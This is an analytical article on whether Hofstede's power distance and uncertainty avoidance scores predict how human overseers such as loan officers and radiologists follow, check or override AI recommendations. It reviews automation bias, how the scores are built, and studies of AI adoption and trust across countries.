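# Uncertainty Avoidance and Power Distance as Predictors of How People Oversee AI Decision Tools

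## What the two country scores measure and what an overseer can do

Power distance and uncertainty avoidance are two measures of national culture that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede built from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. The power distance index (PDI) measures how far a country's less powerful people accept and expect unequal power. The uncertainty avoidance index (UAI) measures how far its people feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations. Researchers have long used both to explain why some countries take up new technology faster than others. Many organisations now use AI tools that recommend a decision and leave a person to accept or reject it, which raises the narrower question of whether the same two scores predict what that person does.

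### One recommendation, four responses

When a tool assesses a loan application and recommends refusal, the loan officer with the formal power to decide otherwise is the overseer. She can follow the recommendation after reading it and finding that it fits what she knows of the applicant. She can check before deciding, by calling the employer or asking for a missing payslip. She can override the recommendation and lend the money; any departure from the recommendation counts as an override, whether or not the tool was right. Or she can rubber-stamp it by clicking "confirm" without looking at anything.

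The bank's log usually has the same entry, "recommendation accepted", for an officer who follows the tool, one who checks and then agrees, and one who never opens the file. An overseer also can't tell from the log whether accepting was a good idea, because that depends on whether the tool was right.

| | Officer follows | Officer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
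| **Tool is wrong** | Over-reliance | Justified override |

Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, treat both as forms of miscalibrated trust, in which the person's trust does not match what the system can do.

A low override rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer can have the same rate as one who reads nothing. In an invented example, a tool issues 1,000 recommendations, 30 of which are wrong. One officer reads every file, catches 24 of the errors and mistakenly overrides six sound recommendations. Her colleague reads nothing and overrides 30 cases at random, correcting only about one error. Both have an override rate of 3%, but the first officer makes 12 wrong decisions and her colleague makes about 58, nearly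 twice as many as the tool would have made on its own.

The override rate is more informative when the tool's error rate is known. If the tool is wrong in 20% of cases and an officer overrides it in 3%, she must have followed a wrong recommendation in at least 17% of cases. In general, for an error rate *e* and an override rate *o*, over-reliance occurs in at least *e* − *o* of all cases when *e* is larger, and under-reliance occurs in at least *o* − *e* when *o* is larger. For the two officers above, the error and override rates are equal, so the minimum is zero and the override rate doesn't show whether either officer relied on the tool too much or too little.

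Even the 17% would not prove that the officer skipped the files, since she may have read each one and found the tool persuasive. To show rubber-stamping, an auditor needs evidence of how she reviewed the files, such as whether she opened the documents. Also, when the bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so half of the officer's decisions may be impossible to check for errors.

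### Automation bias and the law

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over other evidence or one's own judgement. Romeo and Conti distinguish two kinds of error it produces. In an error of commission, the officer acts on a bad recommendation without checking it against anything else. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the tool raised no alert. For example, she misses a forged payslip in an application because the software flagged nothing and she did not look.

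Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental and quantitative studies with 19,774 participants in total. They also summarise earlier reviews, which found that people rely more on a tool when they are overloaded and when its output is difficult to verify. People who see a tool get things right stop examining its output, so they are least prepared for the rare case where it fails. Romeo and Conti add that explaining the tool's reasoning often does little to make decisions more accurate, and that getting people to put effort into verification looks more promising.

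Automation bias is a tendency in a person, while over-reliance is a result in a particular case and can occur without that bias. For example, a loan officer may see that the tool has wrongly refused an application and still confirm the refusal because her manager dislikes overrides. Any attempt to connect power distance to oversight has to account for such cases, since deference to a boss and deference to a machine leave identical records.

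Romeo and Conti raise culture as a possible influence. They cite work by Ge and colleagues in which European Americans put more weight on keeping control over AI, while Chinese participants valued connection with it and were more open to its acting autonomously. Ge and colleagues studied preferences about what AI should be like, not how often Chinese or American loan officers override it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most tools for judging a person's creditworthiness, to design them so that the human overseer can disregard, override or reverse an output. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of her own possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article explicitly calls automation bias. An amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) moved the start of the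 duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Romeo and Conti cite a complaint by Ruschemeier and Hondrich that the Act does not deal adequately with automation bias where humans and machines decide together. The complaint has some force, because a bank could provide a way to override the system that nobody ever uses.

### How Hofstede built the scores

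IBM surveyed its staff around the world between 1967 and 1973. *Individualism and Egalitarianism Can Kill*, a study of coronavirus deaths that uses Hofstede's data, reports that the survey had more than 116,000 respondents from 72 countries, in 20 languages. Hofstede, who worked at IBM as a psychologist, began with the 40 countries with the largest samples and later expanded to 50 countries and three regions. He compared people in the same kinds of job at the same company, so any remaining differences were more likely to come from the country than from the work.

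Power distance describes inequality "from below, not from above", as Hofstede stresses in the text reproduced in Boyd's *Hofstede's Cultural Attitudes Research*. A high score means that subordinates expect the hierarchy and go along with it, whatever their bosses may think. Uncertainty avoidance concerns discomfort in "unstructured situations", which Hofstede describes as novel, unknown, surprising or different from usual. This is not the same as avoiding risk. A banker can price an 8% risk that a borrower defaults. But if nobody in her branch understands how a new tool works, the situation is ambiguous, and she may be uncomfortable even if a bad outcome is very unlikely.

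Each index rests on just three survey questions. For PDI, Hofstede asked employees:

- how often, in their experience, employees were afraid to express disagreement with their managers;
- which of several described types of manager their own boss most resembled;
- which type they would prefer to work for.

Golea and Balogh (2015), in *An Analysis of Organisational Culture Dimensions Within the Hospitality Industry*, set out the types along with the formulas. The autocrat decides quickly and expects obedience. The paternalist also decides quickly but explains the reasons. The consultative manager hears subordinates out before deciding, and the participative manager looks for consensus in the group. The formula is

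PDI = 135 + A − B − 25 × C

where A is the percentage of employees who describe their boss as autocratic or paternalistic, B is the percentage who would prefer a consultative boss, and C is the average answer to the question about fear, from 1 (very frequently afraid) to 5 (very seldom).

In a hypothetical country, 55% of employees have an autocratic or paternalistic boss, 45% would like a consultative one, and the average answer on fear is 3.2 on a five-point scale. The country's PDI is 135 + 55 − 45 − (25 × 3.2) = 65. If employees were a little more fearful, with an average of 2.8, the score would rise to 75. A change of 0.4 in the fear average therefore affects the score as much as a change of ten percentage points on either question about bosses.

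For UAI the three questions concern how often employees feel nervous or tense at work, how long they intend to stay with the company, and whether they think an employee may break its rules. The formula is

UAI = 300 − 40 × S − L − 30 × R

Here S is the average answer to how often employees feel nervous, from 1 (always) to 5 (never). L is the percentage of employees who intend to leave within five years. R is the average answer to whether employees should keep the rules, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). A country scores high if its employees are tense, plan to stay and believe in following the rules.

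The constants 135 and 300 bring real countries' scores roughly into the range from 0 to 100, but neither score is a percentage. In theory, PDI could range from −90 to 210 and UAI from −150 to 230.

The coding is easy to get wrong. Golea and Balogh applied the formulas to 23 employees of one hotel and entered the percentages as fractions, such as 0.913 instead of 91.3. They report a PDI of 82.57, but with whole percentages the same answers give about 164, far above any country's score. For uncertainty avoidance, they also reversed the answer scales. They got a UAI of about 35 and concluded that the staff had low anxiety, although 87% had said they always or frequently felt nervous or held back at work. With the scales in the correct direction, the UAI is about 128. A published "Hofstede score" for a single organisation is worth recalculating before anyone relies on it.

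None of the six questions concerns machines, which is unsurprising for a survey begun in 1967. In several, respondents describe their jobs, such as what the boss is like and how tense the work is, rather than their values. The question about rules is probably the closest to the loan officer's situation, but it makes up only part of one index.

Later questionnaires use the same names for different questions, so two papers can both report on "uncertainty avoidance" and have measured largely different things. The Values Survey Module of 2013, a successor questionnaire, has four items per dimension. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, which tests it, lists among the power distance items one on fear of contradicting the boss, much as in the IBM survey, and a new one on whether an organisation should avoid giving people two bosses. GLOBE, a separate study of managers in 62 societies, has its own uncertainty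 avoidance scale. According to *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a study of job strain, Hofstede's scale mainly measures stress and intolerance of ambiguity, while GLOBE's measures orientation to rules, and the correlation between Hofstede's scores and GLOBE's scores for values is only 0.28.

### The scores of eight countries

The following figures are for eight countries that recur in research on how people use automated advice. They come from Boyd's list. The figures for Poland, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States match those from the 2001 edition of Hofstede's *Culture's Consequences* that Cateora reprints in *International Marketing*.

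| Country | PDI | UAI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 46 |
| Taiwan | 58 | 69 |
| Turkey | 66 | 85 |
| Italy | 50 | 75 |
| Germany | 35 | 65 |
| Poland | 68 (estimate) | 93 (estimate) |
| Israel | 13 | 81 |
| China | 80 (estimate) | 30 (estimate) |

Boyd marks the Polish and Chinese values as estimates. China has the highest PDI and the lowest UAI of the eight countries, and Poland has the highest UAI, so the extremes a researcher would most like to compare largely rest on the weakest data.

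A two-country study can confound power distance with uncertainty avoidance. In the table, Taiwan, Turkey and Poland all score above the United States on both indices. If Turkish and American officers treat a recommendation differently, the difference could come from power distance, uncertainty avoidance, wealth or banking law. China and Israel are more useful for separating the two indices, since each is high on one and low on the other.

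Stating the edition is important because the scores differ between editions. Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix*, the download page for the data from the 2010 book, offers one file with the original values and another with outliers adjusted to fit a scale of 0 to 100, so Greece has a UAI of 112 in one and 100 in the other. The Culture Factor, the consultancy that now publishes scores online, has changed some of them again. Its *Country Comparison tool* gives Australia a PDI of 38, compared with 36 in Boyd's list. Argentina, Austria and Bangladesh keep their old values on both indices. The big revisions have been to individualism, another of Hofstede's dimensions, on which Australia has dropped from 90 to 73.

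A two-point difference between countries matters little, given how the scores work. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* warns that "without comparison, a country score is meaningless". For example, Germany's 35 on power distance is low next to Turkey's 66 but high next to Israel's 13. Hofstede often said that "dimensions do not exist" and that they are products of the imagination that help people to understand. Other researchers have gone further and doubted that the scores are valid at all.

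### Scoring one person

The index formulas cannot produce a score for the loan officer because two of the three terms in PDI are percentages of a group. To score individuals, many researchers use the CVSCALE, a questionnaire that Boonghee Yoo, Naveen Donthu and Tomasz Lenartowicz published in 2011. It covers five of Hofstede's dimensions in 26 items, with five items each for power distance and uncertainty avoidance. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements, for instance that people in higher positions should make most decisions without consulting those below them, or that it is important to have instructions spelled out in detail. A researcher then averages each person's answers to get a score.

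Researchers can use such a number to compare an officer's values with that same officer's overrides. But the CVSCALE items differ from Hofstede's. The CVSCALE items on power distance are about how people in high and low positions should behave, while two of Hofstede's three questions are about what the respondent's workplace is like. The difference is larger for uncertainty avoidance. All five CVSCALE items are about instructions, rules and standard procedures, and none covers nervousness or plans to stay in the job, which supply the other two terms of the UAI. An officer who likes clear procedures and is never tense at work would score high on the CVSCALE, but her answer on nervousness would lower her country's UAI.

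## What theory predicts, and why the predictions conflict

High power distance could make an overseer more or less likely to override an AI tool, depending on whom she regards as her superior. High uncertainty avoidance could also make her more or less likely to override it. Researchers have argued for each of these predictions, and most of their arguments are reasonable given what they assume about the workplace. The predictions conflict because those assumptions differ, and neither score measures the workplace conditions involved.

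### Power distance and who is in charge

In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues argue that people who operate automated systems may treat the system itself as an authority. In a high-PDI society, less powerful people accept instructions from more powerful ones and expect them to be competent and well-meaning, so they watch less closely for mistakes. An operator in such a society who sees the automation as an authority will therefore trust it quickly, check it little and seldom override it.

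Loan officers may not see the tool as an authority, since people normally give software orders. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) calls this arrangement "human-commands-AI-obeys" and argues that an AI system can still gain informal authority when people believe it is more competent than they are. But people can trust a tool without thinking it outranks them, as a nurse trusts a thermometer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, makes the same distinction when it classifies conversations. It counts a conversation as "authority projection" only if the user explicitly places the AI above themselves, for example by telling it that it knows better than they do. Recognising the AI's knowledge of a subject does not count, and neither does carrying out all its suggestions without question. By that standard, we cannot conclude that loan officers see the tool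 as an authority just because they accept its recommendations. They may think it is accurate, in which case an Israeli officer (PDI 13) has as much reason to follow it as a Chinese one (PDI 80).

A different argument does not depend on this assumption about the tool. If a bank's management chooses the software and tells staff to use it, an officer who overrides it is also disagreeing with her managers. Fear of disagreeing with managers is one of the three things the PDI measures, so officers in high-PDI countries should override the software less. Chien and colleagues predict more of this kind of reliance where an organisation encourages people to use automation.

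Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that employees may have to follow a system they distrust. They imagine an AI that recommends how to allocate work. In one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any override. The same software has much more influence when it sets the default. A high PDI should also matter more in that arrangement, because each override forces a subordinate to explain herself to a superior.

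This is the most convincing argument about power distance because it relies on deference between people, which is what Hofstede asked about. An awkward consequence is that a deferential officer should override the tool more if the branch manager thinks it is useless.

An officer who defers to the tool has little reason to open the file. If she defers to management instead, she can still check it, but training her to spot errors would achieve little if she is afraid to act on them.

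Overseers near the top of a steep hierarchy are used to having the last word and may see no reason to defer to software. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), links greater power to discounting advice, mainly because power makes people more confident in their own judgement. In one of the paper's four studies, professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how much they took advice.

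Fan and Liu (2022), in *Exploring the role of AI algorithmic agents*, argue that people high in power distance generally resist algorithms that decide for them, because such people have a stronger sense of status and prefer to make their own decisions. This contradicts Chien and colleagues because the two papers use the term differently. Hofstede's power distance is the extent to which less powerful people accept inequality, whereas Fan and Liu mostly describe what it is like to have power, as in their example of executives who would rather trust their intuition than an AI.

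Fan and Liu's experiment has the same problem. They asked 180 people to judge a shopping assistant with low, medium or high autonomy. To create high or low power distance, they told participants to imagine being either the manager or an employee of a company. Greater autonomy improved ratings of the purchase decision less among the imagined managers. This is some evidence that rank affects how people respond to algorithms, but little evidence about national culture, because imagining being a manager does not change how far someone accepts unequal power. For the PDI to matter, rank would have to make more difference in high-PDI countries than in low-PDI ones, and Fan and Liu did not compare countries.

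### Two radiologists with the same tool

In a hypothetical hospital in a country with a PDI of 80, the head of radiology has chosen a tool that flags possible bleeding on brain scans. The tool flags a bright spot that a junior radiologist takes for a harmless calcium deposit. To override it, she must write a note that the head will read. She has two years' experience and gains nothing by disagreeing with a tool the head supports, so she confirms the bleed.

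The head finds a similar spot on her next scan. She has read tens of thousands of scans, and nobody above her has an opinion about the tool, so she overrides it in a few seconds.

Suppose that junior and senior radiologists in a low-PDI hospital both override 8% of recommendations. In the high-PDI hospital, the juniors override 3% and the seniors 13%. If each group handles half of the scans, the hospital's average is also 8%, and a researcher comparing the two hospitals would conclude that power distance has no effect. If juniors handle 80% of the scans, the average falls to 5%. If they handle 20%, it rises to 11%. The researcher could therefore find fewer overrides, more overrides or no difference in the high-PDI hospital, depending on how the scans are divided, even though each group's override rate stays the same.

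Deference to a superior can also lead junior staff to override the tool. If a department head has already read a scan as clear and the tool then flags it, a junior doctor can agree with the head only by rejecting the tool's recommendation. Junior staff may therefore override often even where power distance is high, and to interpret those overrides, a researcher would need to know what their superiors thought of each case.

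### Uncertainty avoidance: rules, unfamiliar tools and blame

Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* says that uncertainty avoidance includes discomfort with the unknown and a wish for fixed habits and for knowing the truth, but "has nothing to do with risk avoidance, nor with following rules". A lecture on the index, transcribed on Coconote, gives the example that people in uncertainty-avoiding societies tend to drive faster on motorways. Speed is dangerous, but it is a known risk, so it does not make them feel uncertain.

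This distinction implies that a strongly uncertainty-avoiding overseer might prefer a less accurate AI tool if its risk is known. For example, the overseer might choose a tool known to be wrong in 10% of cases over one that is wrong in only 4% but whose errors nobody has measured. Chien and colleagues likewise expect uncertainty avoidance to affect trust especially when automation is unreliable in variable ways, although they do not specify in their general argument whether trust would rise or fall.

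The argument for fewer overrides starts from the wish for clear instructions. A recommendation gives the overseer a definite answer, and overriding it means she must settle the question herself. Hofstede's remark about rules is in tension with his own uncertainty avoidance index, because one of the index's three questions is about rules. James Madison University's *Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions* quotes the statement employees had to judge, that nobody should break the firm's rules, even someone who believes that doing so would benefit the firm. Replacing "rules" with "recommendations" would make this close to a survey question about overrides.

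But the hospital's or bank's procedure determines how much force a recommendation has, because a recommendation is not itself a rule. If the procedure requires a radiologist to read each scan before she sees the tool's output, a rule-abiding radiologist will check more. If it requires her to accept any flag unless a colleague countersigns the override, she will probably override less.

One prediction is that people high in uncertainty avoidance will avoid AI tools, because unfamiliar things make them uneasy. A new system that cannot show its reasoning fits what Hofstede means by the unknown. An uneasy overseer may refuse to use it, or check its output and override it whenever she is in doubt. Cummings-Koether, Durner and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cite research in which high uncertainty avoidance held back clinicians' adoption of AI. They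 also cite work suggesting that people in uncertainty-avoiding cultures prefer predictable, rule-based AI to opaque or probabilistic systems. The findings are compatible if the kind of tool matters. A credit scorecard with published weights might suit someone who would avoid a neural network.

The choice of score could also reverse a result. Alipour (2019), in *The conceptual difference really matters*, notes that researchers often substitute Hofstede's and GLOBE's uncertainty avoidance scores for each other, even though the two correlate negatively. The negative correlation is presumably with GLOBE's scores for how orderly a society actually is, since Hofstede's index correlates weakly but positively with GLOBE's other scores, which measure values.

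People who fear blame favour whichever choice is easier to defend afterwards. In radiology, that often seems to be agreeing with the tool. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Slightly over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the 50% to about a third.

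Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the radiologist's procedure made a large difference to how many people blamed her. Nearly 75% blamed her when she missed the bleed after reading the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. When she had also read the scan before seeing the AI's output, 53% blamed her. A co-author, Grayson Baird, argues that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI give radiologists an incentive not to disagree at all. However, both experiments concerned abnormalities that a radiologist had missed, so they did not measure how much people would blame her for acting on a false alarm.

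People can also regret following a tool more than deciding for themselves. *Would I regret being different?*, a 2025 experiment on social norms and AI use, found that choosing AI increased people's regret, but less so when using AI was the norm. If none of her colleagues trust the tool, an overseer may feel worse after making a mistake by following it than after making the same mistake on her own. Cultural tightness, which is how firmly a society punishes departures from its norms, may also matter.

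Fear of blame is only partly a matter of uncertainty avoidance. An overseer who knows exactly how an error will affect her faces risk rather than uncertainty, in Hofstede's sense. If the person she fears is her boss, power distance may explain her choice better. Her fear reflects uncertainty avoidance mainly when she has no idea how others will judge her.

### Adopting a tool and obeying it

Adoption means starting to use a tool, and obedience means accepting its recommendations once it is in use. The same trait can reduce adoption and increase obedience. In a high-UAI country, for instance, a hospital's staff may distrust an unfamiliar tool and delay its introduction. Management then approves it, writes it into the protocol and trains everyone, and using it becomes routine. The same preference for fixed habits that delayed the tool now makes staff reluctant to override it. High power distance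 could work similarly if junior staff wait for permission to try a tool and then use it exactly as instructed.

Voluntary adoption also changes who appears in the records. Suppose two hospitals have 100 doctors each, with 40 uneasy about AI at the first and 10 at the second. Uneasy doctors override 20% of the tool's recommendations, and the rest override 5%. If everyone must use the tool and handles the same number of cases, the hospitals' override rates are 11% and 6.5%. If the uneasy doctors can opt out and all do, both rates are 5%, and the difference in unease shows up only in how many doctors use the tool.

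### Trust after a failure

Chien and colleagues argue that people in high power distance cultures trust automation quickly but should be slow to restore that trust after a violation. If so, an overseer in such a culture would rarely override the tool at first, override it much more often after a visible failure, and take a long time to return to her earlier rate.

For the slow recovery, they cite a 1992 paper by Brockner, Tyler and Cooper-Schneider on trust in institutions rather than machines. One study followed employees who had kept their jobs through layoffs, and the other looked at citizens who had dealt with legal authorities. In both, the most negative reactions came from people who had been highly committed to the institution and then felt that it had treated them unfairly.

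This evidence is hard to apply to a radiologist and her software. Commitment to an employer is different from accepting unequal power, and a tool that misses a bleed has made an error without treating anyone unfairly. A sharp fall in commitment also doesn't show how long recovery takes. Elsewhere in the paper, Chien and colleagues hypothesise that operators in Taiwan, whose culture they describe as high in power distance, will recover trust faster than Americans because they will keep deferring to an automated authority. This prediction and the earlier one cannot both hold for the same reason.

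### Predicted signs

In the table, a plus sign means the behaviour becomes more common as the country's score rises, and a minus sign means it becomes less common. A question mark means no clear direction follows from the argument.

| Argument | When it applies | Adoption | Checking | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PDI:** the tool is an authority | The overseer places the tool above herself | + | − | − |
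| **PDI:** management backs the tool | Superiors can see or question overrides | + | ? | − |
| **PDI:** a superior doubts the tool | The overseer knows the superior's opinion | − | ? | + |
| **PDI:** the overseer is senior | Few people rank above her | − | ? | + |
| **PDI:** trust after a failure | She had deferred to the tool before it failed | ? | + if trust recovers slowly, − if deference continues | + if trust recovers slowly, − if deference continues |
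| **UAI:** wish for clear rules | Procedure favours accepting recommendations | + for predictable tools | Depends on the procedure | − |
| **UAI:** unease with the unfamiliar | The tool is new or opaque | − | + | + |
| **UAI:** fear of blame | She may have to defend her decision | ? | + if checking helps her defence | − if following is easier to defend, + if overriding is |

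## Surveys of who adopts learning technology and AI tools

Power distance and uncertainty avoidance are known as predictors largely because of adoption surveys, which measure intention to use a tool, trust in it and countries' readiness for it. In 2006, Leidner and Kayworth reviewed 82 articles on culture and information systems. Their review found both dimensions to be important predictors of technology adoption, according to *What Explains Teachers' Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2024). Later surveys are less consistent, and some have conflicting results.

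### Learning technology and other people's opinions

The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, explains people's intention to use a technology by how much they believe it would improve their performance and how easy they believe it would be to use. Ease of use also affects intention indirectly, because people tend to find an easier technology more useful.

Later versions of the model add subjective norms, a person's sense of whether the people who matter to them think they should use the technology. Researchers who add culture to the model often link it to these norms. Srite and Karahanna (2006), in *The Role of Espoused National Cultural Values in Technology Acceptance*, surveyed 181 students from 30 countries at an American university about personal computers, and 116 MBA students about handheld organisers. They measured each student's own values because,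 they argue, predicting one person's behaviour from a country score commits the ecological fallacy, which means inferring something about an individual from a pattern that holds only between groups.

Srite and Karahanna predicted that norms would matter more to students high in power distance, who fear disagreeing with superiors. They expected the same of students high in uncertainty avoidance, because other people's views help to settle whether using a system is appropriate. In a simplified form, the prediction is about *d* in this equation:

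intention = *a* + *b* × norm + *c* × value + *d* × (norm × value)

If *b* and *d* are both 0.1, a one-point rise in the norm raises intention by 0.2 points for a student who scores 1 on the cultural value and by 0.6 points for a student who scores 5. A one-point fall lowers intention by the same amounts. A positive *d* therefore means that students who score higher on the value follow the people around them more closely, whether those people favor the technology or not. It doesn't show that these students are keener on technology or warier of it.

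Srite and Karahanna confirmed the prediction for uncertainty avoidance, but their main findings included no matching result for power distance. They also declined to predict whether people high in power distance would feel more pressure to use a technology, because their superiors might oppose it. For example, a loan officer's manager might doubt the bank's software.

Their test of power distance was not strong, because the people whose opinions counted as norms included friends and classmates, who have no authority over a student, as well as family and professors. A student who would never contradict a professor could still ignore a classmate, and a combined measure would not separate these two responses.

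*Examining the moderating effect of individual-level culture on users' acceptance of E-learning in developing countries* (Tarhini et al., 2017) took a similar approach with 569 university students in Lebanon. This time, power distance as well as uncertainty avoidance changed how much other people's opinions affected the intention to use e-learning. Both studies' results are hard to apply to training at work because employees may have no adoption decision to make, as when a company puts its compulsory safety course on a single platform.

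### Teachers' trust in AI

Viberg and colleagues surveyed 508 schoolteachers in Brazil, Israel, Japan, Norway, Sweden and the United States between November 2022 and June 2023. The teachers rated nine statements about trusting AI-based educational technology, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and completed the CVSCALE. The researchers adjusted for country, age, gender, education, experience, subject, the teachers' other cultural values and how well they understood AI.

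Teachers who scored one point higher on uncertainty avoidance reported 0.14 points more trust in AI (standard error 0.04). The coefficient for power distance was 0.05 (standard error 0.05), which is not statistically significant. When the researchers also adjusted for the benefits and concerns that teachers saw in AI, the coefficients fell to 0.11 and 0.03.

The positive association between uncertainty avoidance and trust contradicts the idea that people who dislike the unknown will distrust AI. It makes more sense given that the CVSCALE measures uncertainty avoidance as a preference for clear instructions and rules, since a teacher with that preference may welcome a tool that gives her a definite answer. The effect is small, though. A teacher one standard deviation above average on uncertainty avoidance would score about 0.1 points higher on trust, while Norwegian teachers scored 0.72 points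 below otherwise similar Brazilian ones. The unadjusted correlation between uncertainty avoidance and trust was only 0.07 and not significant.

The survey did not rule out an effect of power distance either. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.15, so the true effect could be as large as the one for uncertainty avoidance. The survey also provides little evidence about deferential teachers, because it included few of them. The average power distance score was 1.66 out of 5, and even the Japanese sample, which scored highest, averaged only 1.88.

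The teachers' own scores for uncertainty avoidance look nothing like Hofstede's scores for their countries:

| Country | Hofstede's UAI | Teachers' uncertainty avoidance (1–5) | Teachers' trust in AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 92 | 3.30 | 3.35 |
| Israel | 81 | 3.39 | 3.71 |
| Brazil | 76 | 3.93 | 3.69 |
| Norway | 50 | 3.70 | 2.98 |
| United States | 46 | 3.91 | 2.93 |
| Sweden | 29 | 3.65 | 3.21 |

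Japan has the highest UAI of the six countries, but its teachers had the lowest average on the questionnaire. Across the six countries, average trust correlates at about 0.67 with Hofstede's UAI and about −0.29 with the teachers' own averages. Six countries are far too few to rely on either correlation, but a researcher with only one of the two measures would not have seen that the correlations have opposite signs.

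The samples may be part of the problem. All the American teachers came from one school district in upstate New York and the Norwegians from five schools, and 84% of the Japanese teachers were men. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2026), in *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries*, had much better data, from an OECD survey of 278,383 teachers that was designed to be nationally representative. They found large differences between countries in how far teachers saw benefits and risks in AI, but they compared the answers with those of language models, not with Hofstede's scores. Any comparison with Hofstede's scores should consider the teachers who answered "I don't know". Tao and colleagues treated those answers as missing, although not knowing what to think of AI is close to what uncertainty avoidance is about.

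Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues (2025), in *Did Alice Do Wrong?*, gave Canadian and South Korean computing students scenarios in which a student uses generative AI for coursework. The Canadians were more likely to call this unethical and against the rules, even though the universities' policies were functionally identical. Harrington and colleagues suggest that power distance, uncertainty avoidance and individualism all contributed. But South Korea's UAI is 85 and Canada's is 48, and one component of the index is the belief that nobody should break the rules, so one would expect the Korean students to be stricter. Because the two countries differ on several dimensions, it is easy to find one that fits the result afterwards.

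### Software engineers and physicians

Professionals who use AI for their own work are closer to the overseer's situation. *Investigating the Role of Cultural Values in Adopting Large Language Models* (Lambiase, Catolino and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 188 software engineers, again with the CVSCALE, and used a successor to the technology acceptance model that adds influences such as habit, enjoyment and price. Engineers adopted language models mainly out of habit and because they expected to perform better with them. None of the cultural values significantly changed the strength of these influences.

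The survey of 188 engineers by Lambiase and colleagues makes a big cultural effect on adoption among engineers less likely. But they also conclude that companies can encourage the use of language models by pointing to better performance, whatever the cultural differences among their staff, which goes further than the evidence supports. Detecting that an influence is somewhat stronger in some people than in others takes a large sample, and 188 engineers could easily be too few. The survey also provides little evidence about how carefully engineers read the code that a model suggests.

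In the master's thesis *Smart Health*, De Abreu (2024) found that among physicians in Switzerland and Portugal, each additional point on a seven-point scale of uncertainty avoidance was associated with a 0.63-point lower intention to use AI decision support (95% confidence interval −1.11 to −0.15). This is a large effect, but the study had only 32 of its planned 65 participants. De Abreu also measured power distance but reported no result for it.

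Srite and Karahanna's finding about norms was also reversed among the physicians. Among those low in uncertainty avoidance, a one-point rise in perceived support from other people went with a 0.48-point rise in intention. Among those high in uncertainty avoidance, it made no difference. De Abreu counts this as support for the hypothesis that norms would matter more to people high in uncertainty avoidance, although the result was the opposite.

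Uncertainty avoidance went with more trust among teachers but less interest among physicians. The professions differ, and so do trust and intention, but the simplest explanation may be the questionnaires. Two of De Abreu's four items are about rules and order, much like the CVSCALE. The other two are about fear of change: whether a familiar bad situation is better than an uncertain one that might be better, and whether people should avoid changes because things could get worse. Someone could easily agree with the first pair and reject the second. The four items had a low reliability of 0.59, as one would expect if they measured two different things. A liking for rules might increase trust in AI while a fear of change reduces the wish to use it, but this is only a guess, since there were just 32 physicians.

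De Abreu also cites two larger surveys that bear on power distance. Among 450 physicians in Malaysian hospitals, those who saw decision support as a threat to their autonomy were less willing to use it. Among 211 medical students in Vietnam, the opinions of peers, mentors and respected professionals best predicted willingness to use AI for diagnosis. Hofstede gives both countries high power distance scores, 100 for Malaysia on the adjusted scale and 70 for Vietnam. The results fit the argument that people with authority guard it while juniors follow their seniors, although physicians and students in countries with low power distance may well behave the same way. Vietnam's UAI is only 30, although the thesis describes the country as high in uncertainty avoidance.

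### Country scores and AI readiness

Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues (2026), in *The association between national culture and AI readiness*, matched Hofstede's scores for 61 countries with the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index. The consultancy Oxford Insights compiles this index from 40 indicators of how prepared a government is to use AI in public services. The indicators cover government itself, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure.

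Komatsu and colleagues first looked at each of Hofstede's six dimensions separately and then put all six into one regression. These are the results for the two dimensions at issue here and for the two that predicted readiness best:

| Dimension | Correlation with readiness | Standardised coefficient in the joint regression |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.38 | 0.00 (*p* = .97) |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.31 | −0.18 (*p* = .06) |
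| Individualism | 0.55 | 0.44 (*p* = .001) |
| Long-term orientation | 0.47 | 0.52 (*p* < .001) |

Power distance and uncertainty avoidance each correlate with lower readiness when considered separately. In the joint regression, however, power distance has no relationship with readiness, and uncertainty avoidance has a weak one that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. A UAI ten points higher goes with a readiness score about one point lower, on a scale from 0 to 100. Komatsu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that hierarchy may act as a "cultural friction" that slows the spread of AI. Singapore does not fit this explanation well, with a PDI of 74 and the second-highest readiness score.

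Wealth is a rival explanation to culture, since rich countries can pay for data centres, fast networks and digital public services, and also tend to have lower power distance (PDI) scores. Vörös and Choudrie report that emerging economies generally have higher uncertainty avoidance, so wealth is a rival explanation for patterns linked to that score too.

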